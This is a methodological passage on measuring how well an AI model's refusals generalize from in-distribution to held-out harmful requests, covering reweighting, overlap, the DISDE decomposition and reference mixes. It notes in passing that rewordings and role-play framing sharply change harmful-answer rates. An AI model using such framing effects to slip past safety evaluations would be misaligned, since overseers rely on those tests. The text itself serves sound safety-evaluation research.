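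By a rule of thumb, the 500 weighted requests give an estimate about as precise as 307 unweighted ones would. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula's derivation involves too many approximations for the result to be even a reasonable estimate. One problem, which *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also points out, is that the formula does not account for the outcome. In the example, the low-severity requests have both the largest weights and the least predictable answers, so the standard error of the 13.3% rate is about 2.1 points, which is what 254 unweighted requests would give, not 307.

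The raw held-out rate has a standard error of only 1.2 points. If the in-distribution set also has 500 requests, the standard error of the adjusted gap is about 2.5 points, so a gap of 5.1 points is barely distinguishable from zero.

Similar requests reduce precision further. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that benchmark prompts often come in families built from one template, and that a model tends to respond similarly to prompts in the same family. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 500 requests give only as much precision as 263 independent ones before weighting. Weighting would reduce that to very roughly 160.

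Researchers can make weights less extreme by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. Kimura and Hino describe this for training models, where it makes results more stable but adds some bias, and the same trade-off applies to testing. With a power of 0.5, the effective sample size in the example rises from 307 to 435, but the adjusted held-out rate is 10.7% instead of 13.3%, so about half the composition effect remains.

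Where possible, a better solution is to write more of the scarce kind of request. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses importance weights to predict a language model's score on new prompts from its results on an existing benchmark, and recommends diversifying the benchmark when the weights vary widely. In the example, adding 150 low-severity requests to the held-out set would raise its effective sample size from 307 to about 568.

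### Overlap

Reweighting can give the held-out set the in-distribution mix only if every kind of request in the in-distribution set also occurs in the held-out set. If the held-out set had no low-severity requests, the weight for that level would be 50% divided by zero, and the data would contain no information about how the model handles low-severity held-out requests. The held-out set can also contain kinds of requests that the in-distribution set lacks, and these get a weight of zero.

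One way to adjust for many properties at once is to turn each request's text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier trained on the embeddings can estimate the probability that a request came from each set, and with sets of equal size the ratio of the two probabilities is the weight. As the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, adjusting for more properties makes it less likely that an important one is missing, but it also makes the two groups easier to tell apart, which worsens overlap.

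The loss of precision can be estimated from how well a classifier separates the sets. Suppose the log-odds from an ideal classifier follow normal curves of equal width in the two sets. Then:

effective sample size = *n* × exp(−2*z*²), where Φ(*z*) = AUC

| AUC of the classifier | What 500 held-out requests are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 440 |
| 0.7 | 288 |
| 0.8 | 121 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.964 | less than 1 |

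In the worked example, severity alone would give an AUC of about 0.70, and the formula's result is close to the 307 calculated directly. The last row shows the lowest AUC that Kumar and colleagues got when they used their main embedding model to separate benchmark prompts from training prompts. Weights based on those embeddings would be useless even for the benchmark most like the training data.

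Dropping the requests that have no counterpart does not help much. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, proved a limit on how many cases can survive this kind of trimming:

share that can be kept ≤ (1 − classifier's accuracy) / η

Here η is the smallest acceptable probability of belonging to either set. If a classifier identifies a request's set correctly 98% of the time and researchers set η to 10%, they can keep at most 20% of the requests. The result would describe only those unusual requests, not the original sets.

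The weights are unreliable when the sets are so far apart. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) tested two sets of points that an ideal classifier would separate with an AUC of 0.999, about the same as for AdvBench and the training prompts. The weights from a trained classifier were noticeably wrong. Adding data reduces the error slowly. In a simple example with a very large separation, *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that the error shrank only linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

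Reweighting held-out requests using embeddings would weaken the test even if the weights were perfect, because embeddings capture topic, and topic is often what researchers have held out. The weights would favour the held-out requests that look most like training requests, such as a question about smuggling ivory that is mostly about forging customs papers. These requests are the least useful for testing how a model handles something new.

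Weights based on a few rated properties can still work. D'Amour and colleagues explain that overlap on a few properties is enough if those properties capture everything about a case that affects the outcome. For refusals, severity, ambiguity and difficulty would have to capture everything that affects whether the model answers harmfully, apart from whether the request is of the held-out kind. That is a strong assumption, but researchers can examine it.

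### Splitting a gap with DISDE

Cai and colleagues designed their three-part split of a performance loss, called DISDE (short for "distribution shift decomposition"), for datasets that overlap only partly. Instead of giving one set the other's mix, DISDE compares both on a shared mix made up mostly of cases that are common in both. If *p* is the share of in-distribution requests with a given severity and ambiguity, and *q* is the share of held-out requests, then:

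share in the shared mix ∝ *pq*/(*p* + *q*)

To compare the two sets at matching difficulty and severity, researchers can train a classifier to predict which set a request came from, using only the properties they want to hold equal. With sets of equal size, they then weight each in-distribution request by the predicted probability that it came from the held-out set, and each held-out request by the predicted probability that it came from the in-distribution set. Kinds of request that are rare in either set therefore have little influence. If researchers are matching only on a few severity levels, they can calculate these probabilities by counting the requests from each set at each level, without a classifier.

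In the worked example, the shared mix is 33% low, 34% medium and 33% high severity. On this mix, the model's harmful response rate is 6.66% for in-distribution requests and 10.64% for held-out ones. The gap then splits into three terms:

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the in-distribution mix to the shared mix | 6.66 − 8.20 | −1.54 |
| Different behaviour on the shared mix | 10.64 − 6.66 | +3.98 |
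| Moving from the shared mix to the held-out mix | 8.20 − 10.64 | −2.44 |
| Total | | 0.00 |

Only the behaviour term measures generalization. If it is large, the model handles held-out requests worse than in-distribution requests of the same severity and ambiguity. The obvious remedy is to train on some requests of the held-out kind.

A large positive value for the move to the shared mix would mean that the held-out set has more of the requests that are already hard for the model in distribution, such as ambiguous ones. More training on ambiguous requests about familiar topics might then be enough.

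A large positive value for the move to the held-out mix would mean that the model does badly on combinations of severity and ambiguity that are rare in the in-distribution set. DISDE can't distinguish requests that are hard for any model from requests that training hardly covered. Cai and colleagues also warn that the division between the two mix terms is somewhat arbitrary.

The researchers tested DISDE on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, but it was only 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to different behaviour on similar people, and only 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in mix. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they added education and retrained the model on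 West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Most of the apparent difference in behaviour was therefore due to education, which the model and the decomposition had both left out. The same could easily happen in a safety test if the held-out requests had, say, more persuasive cover stories.

Another test used an image classifier's own internal features to describe satellite images. An ordinary classifier lost 7.4 points of accuracy on newer images, almost all of it attributed to the changed mix of images. A second classifier, trained to produce similar features for old and new images, lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 were attributed to its behaviour. The overall drops were nearly the same, but the explanation changed with the features. This is a further reason for safety researchers to describe requests with independent ratings rather than the internal activity of the model under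 test.

No published safety study appears to apply DISDE to refusals. The method allows it, since the features can be any information about a request, and the loss can be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. But DISDE needs some overlap between the two test sets. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that when two sets do not cover the same cases, the usual measure of a change in behaviour is not well defined.

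A single behaviour term can also hide large differences between subgroups. In the worked example, the rate for held-out requests is 8 points higher at low severity but only 1 point higher at high severity. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the two-way split between mix and behaviour by searching for subgroups in which performance falls sharply. Its method requires an expert to set in advance the minimum subgroup size and performance drop that matter, which makes it harder to mistake noise for a finding.

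### Whether to adjust at all

A developer about to offer a model for a new use needs to know how often it will answer harmfully there. If requests in that setting are more severe or more ambiguous than those in the training data, the difference is part of the risk. Suppose the new users are biologists and nearly all their risky requests are ambiguous. The raw gap is then the relevant one, because a rate adjusted to a mix of mostly overt requests would mostly reflect requests that these users rarely make.

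The adjusted gap is better, however, for a researcher who wants to know what training taught the model. The raw gap depends on how someone assembled the two sets, and including more mild requests would change it even with the same model and training.

The raw gap is informative about deployment only if the held-out set resembles what users will send. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test set to real use, even a perfect test result puts no limit on the rate of harm in deployment. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. These were ordinary queries, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send, but there is little public data on that.

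The adjusted gap can leave out a failure of training. If a developer trained only on overt requests, the model may handle ambiguous ones badly for that reason, and adjusting for ambiguity removes this failure from the gap. The adjusted gap then measures only how well the training transfers to a new kind of request at the same severity and ambiguity, which is usually the question in a generalization study.

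Researchers should normally report both the raw and adjusted gaps, since the extra calculation takes almost no work once the ratings exist. The main danger is that a team will emphasise whichever gap looks better. A team with a raw gap of zero and an adjusted gap of 5.1 points would be tempted to emphasise the raw one, so it should decide which gap is its main result before running the test.

### Choosing the reference mix

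An adjusted gap also depends on the mix to which researchers adjust. The worked example gives a different answer for each choice:

| Reference mix (low, medium, high severity) | In-distribution rate | Held-out rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (50%, 30%, 20%) | 8.2% | 13.3% | 5.1 points |
| Held-out (20%, 30%, 50%) | 5.2% | 8.2% | 3.0 points |
| Average of the two (35%, 30%, 35%) | 6.7% | 10.8% | 4.1 points |
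| Mostly mild (90%, 8%, 2%) | 11.3% | 18.8% | 7.5 points |

All four gaps are positive because the held-out rate is higher at every level. If it were higher at some levels and lower at others, the choice of mix could determine which set looked worse. Publishing the rate and the number of requests at each level is more useful than publishing any single adjusted figure, because readers can then apply any mix they want.

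For questions about deployment, the best reference is the mix of requests that users actually send. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, estimate it from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, they multiply the share of benchmark requests that a model does not refuse by the category's share of WildChat queries. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused similar shares of AIR-Bench requests for sexual content (80.6%) and requests about violence and extremism (84.8%). But sexual content made up 5.9% of WildChat queries, compared with 0.8% for violence and extremism, so the estimated frequency of unrefused requests was about 115 per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 12 for violence and extremism.

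These estimates are crude because they assume that benchmark requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones in the same category, and because WildChat's users may not be typical, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, an error of a few percentage points in the refusal rates would matter much less than the sevenfold difference in how common the categories are.

Some harmful answers do more harm than others, so Yu and colleagues also propose multiplying the frequency of harmful answers by their severity. Suppose a harmful answer does 1 unit of harm at low severity, 3 at medium and 10 at high. In the worked example, 100 in-distribution requests would then lead to 15.4 units of harm and 100 held-out requests to 27.1, although the raw rates are the same. These totals depend heavily on the number of units assigned to each level, which is hard to justify. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu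 and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

### Differences that nobody measured

Reweighting can correct only for properties that someone has rated. Because ratings are noisy, it corrects only partly even for those, as happened with ImageNet-v2. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, notes that reweighting stays biased when two populations with the same measured characteristics still respond differently. In a safety test, some of that remaining difference is the failure to generalize that researchers are looking for, and the rest comes from properties they did not measure.

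Unmeasured properties can have very large effects. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used Grok-3 to write 25 new versions of harmful queries without changing their meaning. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Raters would give these versions the same severity, and probably much the same ambiguity, so weights based on those ratings would miss the difference.

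Researchers can at least calculate how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain their result. Suppose role-play framing raises the harmful response rate by 15 percentage points at every severity level. Role-play framing would then have to be 34 percentage points more common in the held-out set, after weighting, than in the in-distribution set to produce the whole adjusted gap of 5.1 points (5.1/15 = 0.34). Researchers could check for a difference that large by reading a hundred requests from each set.

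Another check is to apply the same weights to an untuned model's answers. If its weighted rates on the two sets still differ substantially, the sets probably differ in some way the ratings don't capture. Equal rates are weaker evidence that the sets are alike, since many untuned models comply with nearly every request.
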